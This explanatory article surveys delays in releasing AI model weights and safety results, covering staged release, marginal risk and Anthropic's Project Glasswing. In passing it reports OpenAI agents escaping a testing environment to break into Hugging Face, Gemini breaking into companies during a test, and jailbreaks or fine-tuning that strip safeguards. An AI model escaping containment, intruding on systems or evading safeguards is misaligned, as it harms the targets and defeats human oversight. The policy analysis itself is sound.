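# Delayed Access to AI Model Weights and Safety Results

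## What a delay withholds, and from whom

Delayed access means making people wait for an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or for information about one, after its developer has it. The developer may keep the model's files on its own machines, open the model to a few customers before the rest, or keep a test result private for some weeks. Governments can ask for a delay or, where the law allows, order one. In autumn 2026, two of the largest developers, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), held back models they had already trained.

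### Weights, open release and hosted access

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the model does its task well. A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes them as the values a model has learned during training. The training data and code matter too, but anyone with the weights can run and change the model without the developer's help.

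In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data private and attaches conditions of use. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users type into a web page, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the model's answers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options on a six-step scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open.

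Publishing weights is irreversible. The developer can remove the file from its own site and ask platforms such as Hugging Face, a public library of models, to do the same, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that, as NTIA pointed out, is designed to avoid control by any one party. The holder of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data and costs far less than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can be enough to remove the developer's safeguards, and the altered copy can circulate as freely as the original.

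A developer can restrict hosted access after granting it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release* that the operator of an API can monitor traffic, cap how much each customer uses, and block a user at any time. But some users get around a hosted model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), and Kapoor and colleagues claim only that developers of closed models can cut off malicious use "in theory". Closing an account also doesn't undo what its owner has already done with the answers. Still, a developer can close hosted access that it opened too early. It has no comparable remedy after publishing weights, so the wait before publication is its last chance to change its mind.

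The cost of hardware somewhat slows the spread of published weights by limiting who can use them at first, but it does not remove copies already downloaded. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even at reduced numerical precision, and the processors alone cost $200,000 or more. Many users of such a model instead rent machines in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to succeed than it is against a file on a private computer. But Solaiman and colleagues also point to small versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that run on a personal computer.

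### Four things a developer can hold back

A developer can withhold at least four things during a delay: the weights, use of the model, knowledge of what it can do, and specific findings. It can release one while withholding another.

Weights often come late because the developer opens a hosted version first. Stability AI did this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. By September 2026 the practice was familiar enough that the charts in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped".

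OpenAI withheld use of GPT-6.1 Astra when it delayed the model's release in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. A developer can also restrict its own staff's use of a model. Anthropic is trying out a rule for new models that advance the state of the art: for 14 days after training ends, nobody may use such a model for research on making the next generation more capable. Security and safety researchers may work with it during that time once the company has cleared it for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

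A developer can release a model and information about what it can do at different times. Solaiman treats evaluation results as a separate component that a developer may publish or keep, and at the closed end of her scale only a small group knows that the model exists. In May 2026 Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). For four months, people could use Gemini products without knowing about the break-ins. Outsiders can also hear about a capability before they can try the model. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used a Claude model that the company had not released to help produce a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according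 to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026).

The narrowest thing a delay can withhold is a specific finding, such as an unpatched flaw in a widely used program. An attacker can use such a finding directly, even without access to the model that found it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic found more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems and fixed them before announcing this. A list published before the repairs would have been most useful to intruders.

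Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. This postponement withholds no weights from anyone, since the weights do not exist yet.

A model can still do harm while its release is delayed, an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from a testing environment broke into Hugging Face. A delay in release also does not stop anyone from stealing the weights, so Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect them, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

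### What the time is for

Developers and governments give three main reasons for a delay. One is to find faults before they spread. NTIA explained that each pause in a staged release allows time for safety research and for the risks of one stage to appear before more people get access. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

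Another reason for a delay is to let defenders prepare. If the makers of browsers and operating systems can search their own code with a new model before attackers can, they may repair the flaws first. When Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger of automated hacking, they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. A delay can make that assumption false if it also shuts out defenders. In Cybernews's *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, said that Hugging Face had to use open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, the most advanced of their time. Rathle was describing another company's troubles, but his explanation is plausible, and the same problem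 would apply to any delay that treats defenders as ordinary members of the public.

The broadest reason for delay is to give society time to adapt. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that "societal structures" and safety research can keep up. The blogger objects that GPT-2, which worried some of the same people in 2019, now looks quaint, and that a pause would suit a company whose revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. The second objection concerns motive and doesn't address the argument for a pause. A harder problem is that it is hard to say what would count as society having adapted, whereas a tester can at least report that a known fault has gone.

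Each of these purposes calls for withholding different things. Skilled testers find faults when they have deep access, and defenders need the model itself, while the public mostly needs information about it. A developer that keeps both a model and its test results secret for six months may have used the time well for testing, but it has given the public no time to adapt, because people do not prepare for something they have not heard of.

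### How a delay ends

Anthropic's 14-day rule sets a fixed delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a longer fixed delay, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors. Anyone who knows when such a delay starts can work out when it ends, but it ends on schedule even if the testers have not finished.

A condition ties the end of a delay to its purpose. For a software flaw, the standard condition is "until the patch ships." Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today. When such a delay ends depends on who judges whether the condition has been met and how precisely the developer has stated it. Anyone can see when a software patch ships, but only Anthropic can measure whether its systems have reached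 "a higher standard." The scope of the pause is also uncertain to outsiders. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (Reuters, 2026) refers to new frontier models in general, while Business Today refers to some of them.

An open-ended hold has neither a date nor a stated test. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example, since OpenAI has not described its "bar" and outsiders don't know what to wait for. Such holds can become permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerous gap opening between the power of AI and human control over it. People inside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

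Many real delays mix these forms. Anthropic set a six-week minimum for its training delay in advance, but the company decides the maximum and will extend the delay if safety and security work has not gone far enough by January.

### Who can enforce a delay

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The words "or required" cover a wide range of arrangements.

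The weakest is the developer's own promise, such as the 14-day rule. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Amodei presents his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Reuters noted that 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 he recommends, and attributed the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

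When a contract sets the delay, a second party can complain if it is broken. An outside testing firm might, for example, agree to publish nothing before a model's launch day. But a contract binds only those who signed it, and a lawsuit comes after the damage is done. Terms of use for downloaded weights have the same weakness. Kapoor and colleagues cite the online leak of the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023 as proof of how hard it is to enforce limits on who may have a file.

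A state can impose penalties and bind companies that have made no commitments. Under the law that Amodei proposes, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and a qualified agency could lengthen the waiting period. No agency holds these powers yet.

The remaining enforcers, a key custodian and a computation, both rely on encryption. A custodian holds the key to an encrypted file. For example, a developer could publish encrypted weights today and leave the key with a notary who releases it on 1 June. With a time-lock puzzle, anyone may start to open the file at once, but the computation takes, say, a year. This removes the risk that a custodian might yield to a bribe or a court order, but it also means that nobody can extend the delay if a tester finds a serious fault in the eleventh month.

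### Marginal risk

A delay withholds only what people cannot already get elsewhere. If a rival's model, an older download or an ordinary web search does the same job, holding back a new model protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues gave this idea its usual form in 2024, defining the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology already allow. To estimate it, an analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, sets out the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of an increase, asks how easily defences could adjust, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

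They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They rated it as low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and the models ran on a phone.

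The first of these ratings, from 2024, cannot simply be applied to the models of 2026. It was based on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Those agents ran on closed models, so the episode does not settle what open models add.

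NTIA adopted the same approach and added that analysts should measure the risk of future weights against the weights that are already public, a comparison that bears directly on delays. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights for twelve months, and after four months an open-weight model of equal ability appears. Anyone content with the substitute has waited only four months. For them, the effective delay is the shorter of the developer's delay and the time until a substitute arrives. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that open models lagged closed ones by roughly four months. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model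 over safety concerns* (2026).

However, *S* differs from person to person. A rival's hosted model is enough for somebody who just wants answers, but it is a poor substitute for somebody who wants to remove the safeguards and work unobserved. That person has to wait until comparable weights are public or stolen. The same reasoning applies to a software flaw, where the substitute is somebody else discovering it independently.

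Marginal risk is difficult to measure in advance. NTIA warned that because researchers mostly study models that are already released, the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after the weights are out. A period of hosted use partly addresses this problem, because it can produce evidence about a model while the developer still has the only copy of the weights.

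## Staged release of weights by the developer

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first study what people would do with them. In a full staged release, the developer tests the model internally, opens a hosted version, monitors how people use it, fixes problems, decides whether to continue, and only then posts the weights. Developers often skip some of these steps.

### What each step can show

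Internal tests give the earliest warning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual methods: automated sets of questions, red-teaming (experts try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials, which compare how people perform a task with and without the model. Tests of an open-weight model should also cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning, as OpenAI (2024) told NTIA. If a fine-tuned copy gives a novice much more help with a weapon than existing tools do, the developer has good reason not to release the weights.

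Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang proposes that testers write down beforehand the skill, money and time of the attacker they have in mind. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a passing result means that the model would not help a state laboratory or only that it would not help a student.

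Hosted access adds evidence from real users, who try things that testers did not think of. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. If monitoring finds misuse that the developer can contain only by closing accounts, the developer has a reason not to publish the weights.

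The record of hosted use has gaps, though. It covers people who know the developer may be watching, so it can miss a careful attacker who waits for the weights. It also shows how the model behaves behind the developer's filters, which is weak evidence of how a fine-tuned copy would behave without them.

Fixes have the same problem. A filter that runs on the developer's server no longer protects the model once others can run the weights themselves. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can remove the effect. Such training may still be worthwhile, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that removable safeguards can deter casual misuse, though they add some friction for legitimate users. A developer that repairs a model during the hosted period should therefore test the weights again with the server-side protections switched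 off. If the repair fails that test, the weights are no safer to publish, even though the hosted service is safer.

After the tests, someone must decide whether the developer will publish the weights, prolong the hosted period or keep the weights for good. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) considers this arguably the hardest step, because it combines a technical judgement with a moral one about how much risk is acceptable. The paper argues that a company's safety team or management should not make the moral judgement alone. Engineers in older industries can often look up an approved risk threshold, but general-purpose AI has no equivalent. Unless the developer has said in advance which findings would lead to which choice, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the tests influenced the decision.

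### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk of malicious use as the reason for withholding the full model. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a computer security practice in which researchers delay publishing a flaw so that defenders can repair it first.

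OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, or parameters. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February 2019, followed by the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. OpenAI released the largest, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, 264 days after announcing GPT-2. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) the same day.

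At each stage, OpenAI publicly released a weaker version of the full model, whose use it could not monitor as it could with a hosted service. It relied instead on what it could observe in public and on outside partners, some of whom analysed the largest model before its release. In May it also published a dataset of text from the larger models, so that people could work on detecting such text without having the models.

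Four partners studied GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed its writing, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still identify the model's text after it was fine-tuned.

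The Cornell work gave OpenAI its clearest comparison between sizes. On a scale of ten, readers gave the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small last step made it more inclined to release the full model. An earlier result had pointed the other way: OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times, and that such findings made it more cautious. (A person had helped to select the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.)

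The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a system in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a site with 100,000 posts a day, a detector would make 5,000 mistakes daily if it misjudged 5% of posts and 100 if it misjudged 0.1%.

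OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. In August it had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plan, but it had set no threshold for either. The Middlebury study might have met a strict threshold, but it did not change OpenAI's plan.

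By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of the delay's effect came from other groups also withholding their models. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, their own text generator. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other developers had published models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

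Opinion on the staged release was divided from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers saw it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers must consider how people will use what they publish. The staged release could not settle this dispute, because a lack of visible misuse could mean either that GPT-2 was fairly harmless or that the misuse was hard to see.

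### Later releases and their intervals

| Model | Start of the interval | Weights | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest size | Announcement, 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| Stable Diffusion | Hosted access, 2022 | Leaked | 12 days |
| gpt-oss | Planned launch, mid-July 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted access, 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
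| Mistral Large 4 | Preview, 6 October 2026 | Announced for 27 October 2026 | 21 days planned |

The leak of Stable Diffusion's weights cut Stability AI's staged release short. The company could no longer hold the weights back, whatever it might have learned from a longer hosted period. Solaiman concluded from this that a developer needs protection against leaks during a staged release. A developer that shares weights with selected researchers cannot fully check whether they pass the files on.

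OpenAI took extra time before giving the public any access to gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had planned to launch the model in mid-July 2025. On 12 July, The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted more time to test "high-risk areas" and had given no new date. Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not later retire the model as it retires hosted ones. OpenAI released the weights about three weeks late, on the same day it announced the model.

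Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it with adversarial fine-tuning, training the model towards harmful abilities as an attacker might. According to Zhang, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below a closed OpenAI frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological risk, but the company published the weights anyway. Attackers could already download comparable models, so the release added less risk than one would infer from the scores alone.

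This test examined the weights more directly than anything OpenAI published about GPT-2, and it took far less time. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that OpenAI ran it under its own safety framework, and no outside body oversaw the decision.

A delay between opening hosted access to a model and publishing its weights is poor evidence of safety work. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model and published the weights 11 days later, without giving a reason for the gap. It may have been testing the model, preparing files and documentation, or trying to sell access before anyone else could host it. The gap was nearly the same length as Stable Diffusion's, and outsiders can infer just as little from it about what the developer learned. The French company Mistral AI planned a three-week gap for Mistral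 Large 4, which is also poor evidence of safety work, and a planned release may not happen on schedule.

Commey's model gives a rough idea of how much these lengths matter. Each kind of user is assumed to find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the chance of having found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's rates, which are illustrative and not estimated from data, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, about 3% of the attackers and 2% of the defenders would find a substitute within 11 days, and about 50% and 40% would within 264 days. Since so few users would find a substitute during an 11-day delay, its value depends on what the developer can learn in that time. A nine-month delay leaves time for research, but by the end it may be holding back defenders more than the attackers it was meant for.

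For casual users who would never steal or train a model, λ is close to zero, and even a long delay keeps working until somebody publishes a comparable model.

### How the term changed

In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing the weights of weaker models before those of the strongest. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing its weights. It said the API let it respond to misuse and broaden access over time, and that selling access helped pay for its research. It later called its general approach "iterative deployment", in which people get gradually more capable systems while society adjusts.

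Today "staged release" often means only that a developer opens a hosted model to a few people before opening it to many. The developer might launch without offering fine-tuning or the tools that let a model act on its own, and add them later. This kind of staging need not end with published weights, and a developer can stop at an early stage, as Anthropic did when it kept its Mythos model from the public and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

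Staging probably does little when each model is only a small improvement on the last. The previous model's release has already served as a trial, and a developer that tests its models well, protects them against jailbreaks and monitors their use may learn little more from a limited initial release. Staging matters more if the developer does those things badly, or if a small improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible.

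Small increases in capability can add up over several releases. GPT-2's credibility score rose by 0.19 points in the last step, which OpenAI found reassuring, but the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could find every step acceptable and still release a model it would have rejected at the outset. It can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed, older one.

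### Tiers, or openness by default

Özcan and colleagues want to replace case-by-case decisions with tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would limit downloads to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Some future models might not qualify for any open tier.

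Özcan and colleagues base their case partly on inconsistency among developers. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, though Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks do not measure the risk Anthropic warned about. Still, tiers would work only if developers adopted common standards, which do not yet exist. Weights released to the credentialed tier could also leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did.

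Brooks makes the opposing case in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" about its future models. Brooks sees an unspoken agreement to publish weights only for models behind the frontier. As a result, anyone who needs the best models must rent them from a few companies, and cannot inspect them, adapt them freely or keep sensitive data from the provider. Brooks argues that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify this, and that banks, security firms and suppliers of dangerous materials can also block misuse.

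Hugging Face's response to the July break-in supports the point about dependence. Commey recounts that the hosted frontier models the company tried first refused requests containing real attack commands, so it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the evidence from reaching an outside provider. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, which weakens Brooks's earlier claim, from August 2025, that the best models offer attackers only negligible advantages.

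The two sides are closer on procedure than they sound. If safeguards prove necessary, Brooks would accept requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons. They differ on the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would allow a model's open release only with credible evidence that its developer can manage the risks, while Brooks would restrict a model only if the evidence gave confidence that its risks were unacceptable. If Krueger is right about the limits of testing, a strict version of the first rule could keep frontier weights closed indefinitely. The second rule faces the problem NTIA raised, that evidence arrives only after publication.

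Commey's results suggest that no single rule will suit every model. Two equally capable models can need different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for only one of them, so tiers based on capability alone would sometimes misclassify models. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanent controlled access in 18.3%. These shares reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. The results depended heavily on how much casual misuse publication was assumed to enable. Permanent controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest. Nobody has measured the amount of such misuse for a frontier model, and a hosted period provides only indirect evidence of it because the people who would misuse the weights may never open an account.

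## Early access for defenders

Besides exposing a model's faults, a limited release can give defenders a head start on attackers. During the early-access window, the selected organisations scan their code with the model, check which of the reported flaws are real, write and test patches, and ship them. The patches protect a user's machine only once the user installs them.

A patch can temporarily increase the danger to users who are slow to install it. An attacker who compares the old and new versions of a program can often work out what the patch fixed, then attack anyone still running the old version.

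### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to reach this level soon.

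Eleven organisations joined as named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source foundations to support maintainers. Confidentiality agreements at first kept partners from publishing what they found, but Anthropic lifted the restriction about a month later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

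On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether it chose well.

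Glasswing ran as a separate programme for six months. On 6 October, Anthropic merged it into its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards on other Claude models. Early access continued after the merger. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models still block most cyber work. Attackers could get around this restriction with a rival's model that lacks such safeguards, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

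### Findings and repairs

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how well early access can work. The company tried an early version of Mythos Preview on the browser's code, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in this trial. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The increase from 22 to 271 may not be due to the model alone, since Mozilla's engineers had been practising with such tools since February.

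They also had a way to discard false alarms. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a few months earlier open-source projects knew AI-written bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop", easy to produce and slow to check. Software that lets a model run the code can test each suspected bug and drop those it cannot reproduce before a person reads the report.

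Mozilla had advantages that many defenders lack. It controls its own code and releases, and it employs engineers who could put other work aside. Firefox also updates itself by default, so fixes reach users sooner.

Volunteers maintain much of the other software that the internet depends on. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical.

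Anthropic still had to report the flaws, and the maintainers had to repair them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Published counts of repairs seem to contradict each other because they cover different sets of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) repeats the company's May figures for open-source flaws of every severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that in October Anthropic combined its own scans with a survey of partners, who had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds the number of patches.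 *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by the security company VulnCheck, uses Anthropic's public ledger, which covers only Anthropic's own open-source scan.

| Source and date | Flaws counted | Number | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| Coopersmith, 22 May | All open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 |
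| Punto Informatico, October | Flaws from 33 organisations and Anthropic's scans | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 |
| VulnCheck, 2 November | All findings in Anthropic's open-source ledger | 37,966 | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 repairs as the result of the whole project. That figure is far too low because it leaves out partners' repairs to their own products, which presumably account for most of the 9,300 patches. The ratio of 217 repairs to 37,966 findings is also not a fair repair rate, because Anthropic had not yet checked or reported many of those findings.

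The ledger probably omits some open-source repairs too. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic. Even that number can understate how many bugs were involved, because Mozilla and others sometimes put many into one entry.

Garrity has stronger evidence for the trend. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, and he argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. An attacker could also find it in the meantime. Of the 442 catalogued flaws, Garrity has so far identified only two that attackers have exploited. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws in time.

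Even in the October figures, only about 7% of the flaws had patches. That percentage is rough because, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out, organisations sorted their findings in different ways. None of the four counts shows how many users had installed the patches.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings without human review to open-source maintainers who have applied for it. This speeds up reporting but leaves the maintainers to check the findings. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

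From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days from its report, instead of 90, to fix a serious human-reviewed flaw before publishing it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says it increasingly sees others rediscover the same flaws, so keeping them private protects users for less time than it used to. The new deadline may lead maintainers to patch faster, but if they miss it, attackers will get the details before a patch exists. Anthropic will agree to longer timelines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

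### Daybreak and Gold Eagle

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it planned to widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, but it later released Claude Fable 5, a broadly available model with similar blocks.

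Restricting only the hacking functions lets everyone use the rest of the model immediately. But anyone who gets around the filter can use those functions too, and the filter has to distinguish defenders from attackers whose requests may look the same.

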